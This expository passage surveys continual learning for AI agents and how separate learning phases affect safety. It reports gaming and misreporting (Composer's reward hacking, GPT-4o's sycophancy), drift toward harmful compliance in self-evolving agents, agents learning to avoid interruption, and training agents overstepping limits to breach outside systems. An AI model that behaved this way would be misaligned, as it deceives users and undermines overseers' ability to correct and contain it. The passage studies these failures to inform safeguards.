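Here c is the context, q the question and a the answer. B and b are the amounts of computation allowed while the user waits, with b much smaller than B. In the preparation step S, the model follows an instruction to draw inferences from the context and rewrite it in a more useful form, c′. If the context lists a shop's sales, for example, the model might work out the daily totals in advance. c′ is ordinary text, and the model's weights don't change.

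To test this, Lin and colleagues took 7,500 school-level math word problems and 60 problems from AIME, an American math competition, and split each into a context and a question. With preparation, models needed about a fifth as many tokens at answering time to reach the same accuracy. Further preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems.

Preparation did not always help. OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. On the word problems, models that could write long answers did slightly better without preparation, possibly because the notes contained distracting material. Five sets of notes generally worked better than ten. Preparation helped more when the question was easy to predict from the context.

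Whether preparation saves money depends on how many questions share a context. If the model writes P tokens in advance and answers n questions with b tokens each, the average cost per question is

P / n + t · b

where t is the price of a token at answering time relative to one written in advance. Lin and colleagues set t to 10, because fast responses can cost roughly ten times as much. Suppose preparation takes 30,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. A single question then costs 32,000 units instead of 10,000, but with ten questions the average falls to 5,000. Preparation pays from the fourth question onwards. If both kinds of token had the same price, it would pay only from the 38th. In Lin and colleagues' test with ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in the single-question baseline.

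Letta, where several of the researchers work, describes its commercial version in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). One agent talks to the user, and a second edits the first one's memory in the background. The second agent can use a slower, stronger model because nobody is waiting for it. Running it more often improves the memory but uses more tokens.

Notes written after every session can also become disorganised. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a service, still a research preview, that cleans them up. Each job takes a store of notes and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds patterns it finds across the sessions and writes the result to a new store. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can discard the new version. A job typically takes minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges its standard token rates, so the cost grows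 roughly in line with the number and length of the transcripts.

Developers can review new notes first or let them take effect automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Review can stop a note from taking effect, but reading the notes doesn't show whether the agent performs better with them. The announcement reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal software company, but it doesn't describe the tests. A rate that rises about sixfold must start at about 17% or less, so the agents were failing at most of these tasks beforehand, and the result is weak evidence about agents that already work fairly well.

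### Training a model to rewrite the notes

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, used reinforcement learning to train a model, the consolidator, to reorganise an agent's notes. Their system works as follows:

1. After each session, a fixed language model writes new notes and links them to the record of that session. It does not look at older notes.
2. After a set number of sessions, the system gathers the new notes and any older ones that the agent has recently used.
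3. The consolidator searches these notes, checks the original records where necessary, and writes a replacement set.
4. The replacement set takes the place of the whole group. Anything that the consolidator did not write again disappears from the agent's memory.

During training, the consolidator writes several replacement sets for the same notes, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. The reward for a set N is

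r = U(N) + α [ U(N) − average U(N with some notes removed) ]

where U is the average return of a fixed agent that uses those notes on test tasks, and α sets the weight of the second term. Suppose an agent has a return of 0.6 with the full set and 0.4 when random notes are missing. The bracket is then 0.2. If every note had a duplicate, removing a few might change nothing and the bracket would be close to 0, so training favours short sets in which each note is useful.

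Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments. They then tested it on ScienceWorld, on household tasks in ALFWorld, and on websites in WebArena. The table gives success rates in per cent and, in brackets, the final size of the notes in tokens.

| Notes | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Best competing method | 34.1 (80,918) | 58.4 (62,947) | 52.0 (890) |
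| Consolidator before training | 31.4 (5,700) | 59.2 (6,900) | 46.6 (1,067) |
| Consolidator after training | 41.1 (6,947) | 60.2 (10,954) | 52.3 (927) |

The consolidator kept the notes short even before training, so most of the compression comes from replacing whole groups. Training mainly improved what the notes contained. Training added 5.7 points on WebArena, which the consolidator had never seen, but the full system beat a much simpler competitor there by only 0.3 points. The system's large lead was on ScienceWorld, where the consolidator had trained. The token counts exclude the consolidator's own computation.

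On ScienceWorld, rewriting the notes every 10 sessions worked better than rewriting them after every session or every 20. One session provides too little evidence for general lessons, while 20 may produce more notes than the consolidator can handle. The interval mattered less on ALFWorld. Like Spens and colleagues' controller, the system learns what to do in an offline phase but not when to start one.

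The consolidator can also generalise too much. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The untrained consolidator had kept notes on where such objects were, but the trained one replaced these details with general advice on examining objects. The agent searched the wrong desk and failed. Without this type of task, the benefit of training on ALFWorld rises from 1.0 point to 4.9.

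### Moving recent text into weights

Two research groups wrote 2026 papers called *Language Models Need Sleep*, and one later changed its title to avoid confusion. The renamed paper, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, concerns text that no longer fits in the context window. A language model normally keeps intermediate results for everything in the window in a cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the total computation for consulting it grows with the square of the length. Some models therefore add "fast weights", a table of numbers that has a fixed size and changes as the model reads. A simple version of the update is

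W ← αW + βvkᵀ

where k encodes what to look up later, v encodes what the lookup should return, and α and β control how much old information the model keeps and how much new information it writes.

Lee and colleagues' model sleeps whenever its context window is full. It stops reading, passes the text through its layers N times, and updates the fast weights on each pass. It then clears the cache and continues reading. When it answers a question, it makes only one pass, so the user does not wait longer.

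The extra passes let the model do more computation on the text before it disappears. In one test, the model read four rows of 24 digits and lost each row from its cache before reading the next. It then had to give the first digit of each row after 32 steps of a fixed rule. With one pass per row, it got all four digits right about 10% of the time, close to chance. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four to over 30%.

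Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models on arithmetic problems hidden among distracting text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and problem | One pass | Most passes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, six operations | 41.9 | 61.5 (4 passes) |
| Ouro, eight operations | 21.0 | 27.2 (4 passes) |
| Jet-Nemotron, six operations | 74.2 | 81.2 (6 passes) |
| Jet-Nemotron, eight operations | 35.1 | 38.8 (6 passes) |

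Sleep often made little difference on problems with two or four operations, which the models could mostly solve anyway. With a window of only 512 tokens, however, sleep raised Ouro's accuracy even on two-operation problems, from 59.6% to 90.5%. Training takes roughly N times as much computation and can become unstable. The question also came before the text in these problems, so the model could use it to identify relevant information while processing the text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that Lee and colleagues used synthetic data designed for this kind of reasoning, which leaves open whether the method helps models trained on ordinary web text adapt to new material.

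In Lee and colleagues' training procedure, the fast weights start at zero for each new sequence. The method extends what a model can use within a task but does not build up skills from one task to the next. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, aim for more lasting changes. Their model has several blocks of weights that update at different rates, so the fast blocks hold recent material and the slow ones hold older knowledge. Before a fast block overwrites its contents, the model sleeps:

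1. It calculates the block's new weights but does not apply them.
2. It activates a small set of extra weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only these extra weights, using text that it has generated itself, until the updated model behaves much like the old one.
4. It applies the new weights to the fast block and clears any extra weights that block gained in earlier sleeps.

In the "dreaming" stage that follows, the model writes practice texts about new material, selects the most promising, and fine-tunes a separate copy of itself on each. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for each text that improves its copy's performance on a test.

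Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage after the passage was removed. They compared their system with SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model to write its own training texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
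| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Complete sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the dreaming stage, and SEAL already achieved much of it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model for every practice text takes a lot of compute. Behrouz and colleagues note that this limits SEAL to few texts. On a set of visual puzzles, their system solved 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test had only eight held-out puzzles.

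### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models on users' reactions and releases new versions several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

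0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The learning rule follows the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

Cursor trains its model with a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its reward. The gradient estimate requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model before it can collect more. One cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

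The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model improved mainly by making fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

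In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give these steps:

1. The current version works for users, and the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. The learner updates all the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of programming tests, which serve as a gate against serious regressions.
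4. If the results are good, the company releases it and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In a comparison between groups of users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They say the signal is noisy and requires large batches, so the method would be hard to use in a product with few users. Feedback currently arrives within an hour of an edit, but will arrive later as agents take on longer tasks.

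Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It used tools, such as a program that reads files, by issuing commands. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earned 1 and failure earned −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid command would avoid any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

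Composer also started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect, because a model that cheats does not give users what they want. Their argument holds only if the cheating annoys people, and training on user approval can reward behaviour that pleases users but harms them.

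Models can also find exploits in synthetic tasks. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

### Whether new training erases old skills

An agent that only rewrites its notes cannot lose skills stored in its weights. It can lose a useful fact, but a developer who has kept the old notes can restore it. Retraining the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting.

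*RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. A small example suggests a reason. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, both correct, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Reinforcing its own correct answers might lead to 80% A and 20% B. Training it to copy a textbook that always gives B would lead to 100% B. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Because the first model has changed less, it has probably kept more of its other skills.

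A model that learns from its own answers can still lose earlier gains, as Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics model did when it was then trained only on user requests.

Behrouz and colleagues tested forgetting by teaching a model to translate two languages it had not seen, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that learned both in sequence from examples in its context lost most of what it had gained. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one language. The sleeping model retained more with each added consolidation stage, and with three stages it scored nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. It freezes its old weights while it trains the extra ones, so the old weights are protected during that step. However, the test measured retention of only two new skills, and a deployed model has thousands of older ones. Cursor's tests before each release have a similar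 limit because they can detect forgetting only in the skills they cover.

### Are long contexts enough?

Researchers disagree about whether models need to update their weights after release. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that they do, but first sets out the case against. Training on millions of varied tasks makes models better at learning within a session, and context windows keep growing. New employees often need six months to become productive, so a model that could hold six months of experience in its context might not need to store any of it in weights. Training uses data very inefficiently, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

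Ye and colleagues' results give this view some support. Their agent's success rate on ScienceWorld rose from 28.7% to 41.1% with fixed weights and about 7,000 tokens of notes, which fit easily in modern context windows. Text may be enough for lessons that fit into a few pages, and a developer can read and correct it.

Patel's first objection is that much of the relevant experience can't come from training before release. Thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, but they can't replay a court case or the founding of a company. Models can get that experience only in deployment. He estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power on deployment, without improving their models in the process. His second objection is that it isn't practical to keep extending a context with every user's experience. Compressing experience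 into weights would save space and, he argues, also help a model generalise.

Behrouz and colleagues also favour weight updates. They compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but cannot form new memories. Their language test is some of the more direct evidence for weight updates, since the model that relied on its context did much worse when it had to learn two languages in sequence. Sutton's objection to frozen policies leads to the same conclusion.

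Patel also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told him that performance can fall when a model is run on longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a sign that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones. But the remark is equally consistent with a problem that could be fixed simply by training on longer contexts.

A company can already train models on feedback from deployment when it arrives within hours and from a very large number of users, as Cursor does. Patel's examples have neither fast feedback nor many users. A lawyer's agent may wait a year for one verdict, and it would learn almost nothing from that verdict through a policy gradient. Updating weights in such cases would require methods that learn far more from each experience, but the agent could use a note about the verdict the next day.

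## Whether a separate learning phase makes agents safer

Cursor can test each version of Composer before releasing it because the model's weights stay fixed between updates. Developers of such a system can choose the test situations, compare the new policy with the previous one on the same tasks, and go back to the previous one if necessary. An agent that updates every 40 milliseconds makes about 2 million updates a day, so it no longer uses the policy that developers tested the day before.

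The case for a separate learning phase therefore depends on how much the tests can reveal. It also assumes that the agent can do little harm while it is still learning.

### Judging a policy without running it

Trying out a bad policy can be costly or dangerous. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore estimate a new policy's return from records of what other policies did. They use importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by the product of its importance ratios, the same ratios that V-trace uses to correct for staleness:

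estimate from one run = R × π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)

R is the return of the run and T is its number of steps. The average over all runs estimates the new policy's expected return.

Estimating a new policy's value from recorded runs can expose extrapolation error before release. In the earlier two-action example, the old policy went left 99% of the time. Left was worth 1.0 and right 0.8, but the network estimated right at 1.05. For a new policy that always goes right, each recorded run to the left has a weight of 0 and each run to the right has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. If 10 of 1,000 runs went right, the estimate is 10 × 100 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.8, which is correct. If 13 went right, the estimate is 1.04, and the new policy wrongly looks better than the old one. About one time in five, 13 or more runs will go right. Dividing by the total of the weights instead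 of the number of runs would remove the error here, although in general it makes the estimate slightly biased.

Longer runs make the problem much worse, as do longer answers from a language model. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the run's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so it can count as much as 38 runs with a weight of 1.

The method needs more data the further the new policy departs from the old one. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps. If the new policy splits its choices 60% to 40%, the effective sample size of 1,000 recorded runs is about 460. If the split is 90% to 10%, about 20,000 recorded runs are equivalent to one run of the new policy. Logged data can therefore support small revisions much better than large ones.

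*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) offers an alternative for long tasks, where importance sampling fails. Its algorithm estimates a model of the environment from the data and looks for a better policy in that model. Wherever the data contain too few examples of an action, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the old one did. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes the resulting guarantee, which has the form

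probability that [ return of new policy ≥ return of old policy − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ (zeta) is a tolerated loss and δ (delta) is a tolerated chance of error. The original method needs to know the old policy's probabilities, which a hospital's records of its doctors' decisions, for example, would not contain. The 2019 paper deals with the case where the developer has to estimate them. Unlike importance sampling, this approach depends on a model of the environment.

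### A test with a known error rate

An estimate alone does not tell a developer whether to release a policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the estimate into a gate. The user chooses a minimum return and a value of δ, and the algorithm proposes a policy below that minimum with a probability of at most δ. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm sets aside four-fifths of the recorded runs for testing.
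2. It uses the other fifth to choose one candidate policy that it expects to pass.
3. It calculates a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test runs.
4. If the bound is at or above the user's minimum, it proposes the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use.

One way to calculate the bound is

lower bound = average − t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns, n is the number of test runs and t depends on δ. Suppose the old policy earns 0.50, the weighted returns average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 5%. With 400 test runs, the lower bound is about 0.52 and the candidate passes. With 100, it is about 0.43 and the same candidate fails.

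The algorithm tests only one candidate policy because each extra test is another chance to accept a bad one. If a developer independently tested 20 bad policies that each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds of bound. The most cautious makes no assumption about the distribution of the weighted returns, the formula above assumes that their average is normally distributed, and the third estimates the distribution by repeatedly resampling the data. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the cautious bound needed 900 runs before it allowed an improvement. Keeping candidates closer to the old policy reduced this to 400. The resampling method needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. The algorithm was allowed to wrongly approve a policy in up to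 5% of cases. It did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a small grid world or an advertising task based on real data.

Alternating between acting and learning also helped. The two less cautious versions reached an average return of about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they learned from 200 runs in a single batch. They reached between 0.7 and 0.86 when they collected the 200 runs in batches of 50, using the best policy approved so far for each batch. Better policies produced data about better behaviour, so the algorithm could confirm further improvements.

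However, repeated releases weaken the guarantee. The original paper gave the chance of at least one bad approval over k rounds as at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 releases and no longer guarantees anything. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, would reach that point in about four days. To keep the total at 5% over 100 releases, each test could allow an error rate of only 0.05%, which requires more data.

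*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar gate to a self-driving policy. A candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This is stricter than KataGo's gate, which passes about half of all candidates that are no better than the network in use. But if the estimate for the current policy is too low by chance, the gate becomes easier to pass.

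All these guarantees concern the return, so they are useful only to the extent that the reward measures what the designers want. For example, a program that fooled its timer would pass with a very high score. The guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because the environment changes.

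### The test that offline learning still needs

Lange and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from their cart-and-pole task. They trained good policies without further acting, but found it harder to separate learning from testing. They call this separation "the real problem", because an agent with only stored data can't tell which of its policies is best or when to stop training.

Short tests on the machine could also mislead Lange and colleagues. After 105 episodes, one policy balanced the pole without trouble in its one short test, but let it fall several times in five longer tests of up to four minutes each. It needed 845 steps on average to stabilise the pole for good, compared with 71 for the policy they finally chose. Some later policies did badly only when a test began near the end of the rail. From other starting positions, they performed about as well as the policies before and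 after them.

The value estimates can help a developer decide when to stop training. As training progresses, the lowest and average estimated costs move apart, which suggests that the network has learned a route to the goal. A developer who knows the final values from an earlier successful run can train a new network until its values approach them. The developer can also train a new network on the old data in the original order, with the original settings, and stop at the same point. Both methods depend on an earlier success, and the policies still need testing on the machine. These tests are harmless if the only danger is a falling pole, but with a dangerous machine they bring back some of the risk that offline learning was supposed to avoid.

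### A release that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the two signals are averaged, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

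Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

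The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a trial that asks users whether they are pleased. KataGo's self-play had a similar weakness, since an opponent that shared KataGo's blind spot could not reveal it.

Even a well-designed test can miss rarer faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss the fault about 90% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If each had one conversation a week, about 5,000 of them would receive the dangerous advice each week.

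Having a separate learning phase did help OpenAI recover. The company changed the model's general instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If the model had learned continuously from users' ratings, OpenAI would have needed to save copies regularly and work out which one came before the problem. But restoring an old version does not undo the effects the newer one had while it was in use.

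OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. It acknowledged that its tests will not catch everything and that some problems appear only in real use.

### Agents that change while they work

An agent that learns while in use has to explore, and exploration can do harm even when the policy is good. On Lange and colleagues' pole-balancing machine, taking one random action in 20 meant about one per second. These random actions regularly made the pole fall, even with policies that could balance it for several minutes without exploration.

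The agent's behaviour also affects the data it learns from. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and their ratings, then consulted them in later conversations. The agent ran for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning, although ten questions are too few to detect a small change.

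The agent's model had fixed weights throughout, so freezing the weights does not stop an agent that keeps notes from changing. Shao and colleagues found a similar effect with a coding agent that worked on real programming problems for three rounds and kept the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. In a separate experiment, a program optimised the workflow of another coding system, meaning the order in which the system calls its language model and combines the answers. Shao and colleagues also tried adding a short prompt to each system. They told the first that past experience was only a reference, and asked the second to consider safety when combining answers.

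| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent with notes stopped refusing nearly half of the requests, but it carried out only about a fifth. In both cases, the prompt recovered little of the loss.

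Some of this drift happened in separate optimisation phases. The program improved the workflow over 20 iterations before anyone tested its safety, and it chose the version that did best on ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow asked for three independent answers and combined them, and the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, including more harmful ones. Models that trained themselves on coding problems they had invented also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even when the problems were harmless. A separate phase does not prevent such changes, but it gives developers a chance to find them if they test for safety as well as performance.

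Developers can get some of the same protection for notes. If an agent adds new notes to a separate copy, as Anthropic's Dreams service does, developers can test the agent with that copy before using it. Testing would delay useful lessons, and the refund example suggests that one bad entry may be enough to cause trouble.

### Interrupting an agent that is learning

People who supervise a robot may need to stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask whether a learning agent will come to avoid being stopped. They imagine a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the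 outside work more important.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When someone presses a stop button, a different policy chooses the agent's actions. The aim is for the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and whether it does depends on its learning rule.

Suppose an agent in state X can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to state Y. In Y it normally earns another 1 and returns to X, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving between the two states is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying in X is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in Y, moving there is worth at most 1.75.

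Q-learning still learns to move to Y because its targets exclude the forced actions. SARSA's targets include them, so it learns to stay in X and avoid interruptions. SARSA becomes safe in this sense if its update is changed slightly to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, when someone interrupts the agent.

These proofs cover agents that learn in a table and explore every action indefinitely. To leave enough room for exploration, the agent must sometimes ignore the button. In one schedule, the chance that it obeys in a given state after n visits is

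1 − c / √n

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent ignores one command in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. This would be hard to accept in a machine that can injure someone. The result also describes behaviour after unlimited learning and does not rule out a temporary tendency to avoid interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe in the same way. These methods include PPO and GRPO, which developers use to train many language-model agents.

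A separate learning phase partly avoids the problem of agents learning to prevent people from stopping them. Developers can train a policy without interruptions and add a stop button afterwards, when the policy can no longer learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong say that the problem arises when an agent keeps learning in a changing environment. It can also arise during training if people stop the agent and it learns from those runs.

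"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open the question of planned interruptions, such as a one-hour stop at 2 a.m. every night. An agent that expects the stop should prepare for it, for example by finishing a delicate task early, without trying to prevent it. An agent that acts during the day and learns at night would need this ability.

### When training involves acting

A strictly offline phase can't harm anything outside the computer, because the agent only processes stored data. But much of the training language-model agents receive before release is online. They learn from rollouts in which they run commands, use software and sometimes have access to a network.

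In 2026, agents in training runs and tests reached systems outside their intended limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in response. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a breach in July began in one of OpenAI's security evaluations and reached working systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had not been released to the public, so no release test could have prevented this.

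In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Its reasons included the breach and early evidence that a coming model might have cyber capabilities in the most dangerous category of OpenAI's safety rules.

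If training is separate from deployment, a developer can stop training a new model while its released models continue to serve users with fixed weights. Stopping a single system that both serves users and learns from them would be more disruptive, although the developer could switch off only the learning.

The boundary between testing and use can also be unclear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some OpenAI staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access. Before allowing limited use again, the company used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

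Task length helps explain why earlier tests missed these failures. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unwanted action in each hour of work, 99% of one-hour tests will show no such action. Over 100 hours, the chance of at least one rises to 63%, even if the agent learns nothing new.

These events suggest that a developer should justify training as well as release. A developer could do so with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In its sketches of safety cases for AI, Anthropic says the argument should ideally limit the probability of a catastrophe from either training or deploying a system. It doubts that anyone can prove real-world safety mathematically, and it expects a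 full case to need detailed measurements and possibly hundreds of pages.

An agent's policy changes throughout a training run, so evidence about its first version may not apply to later ones. Compared with a safety case for a finished model, one for a training run would therefore have to rely more on external safeguards, such as limits on the agent's network access, and on tests at intervals during the run. If the agent's abilities grow quickly, these tests have to be frequent.

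### Rules for systems that keep learning

Rules that focus on released products may miss risks during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with the EU's AI Act and a California law on advanced AI, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases involving the risk of a model evading human oversight.

Article 15 of the AI Act also covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. The refund agent has this kind of loop, whether or not the law would class it as high-risk.

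Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If every learned change counted as a substantial modification, continual learning would be almost impossible. The article therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan might allow a company to use images from more hospitals to retrain a program that reads X-rays, if each new version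 meets a stated standard of accuracy. Using the program to detect a different disease would normally fall outside such a plan.

These arrangements suit a system that learns in batches, because its developer can test each version against the agreed standard before releasing it. An agent that updates at every step would have to stay within the agreed limits without such tests. Its developer would need to restrict what the updates can change, or monitor the agent closely enough to stop it when it reaches a limit.
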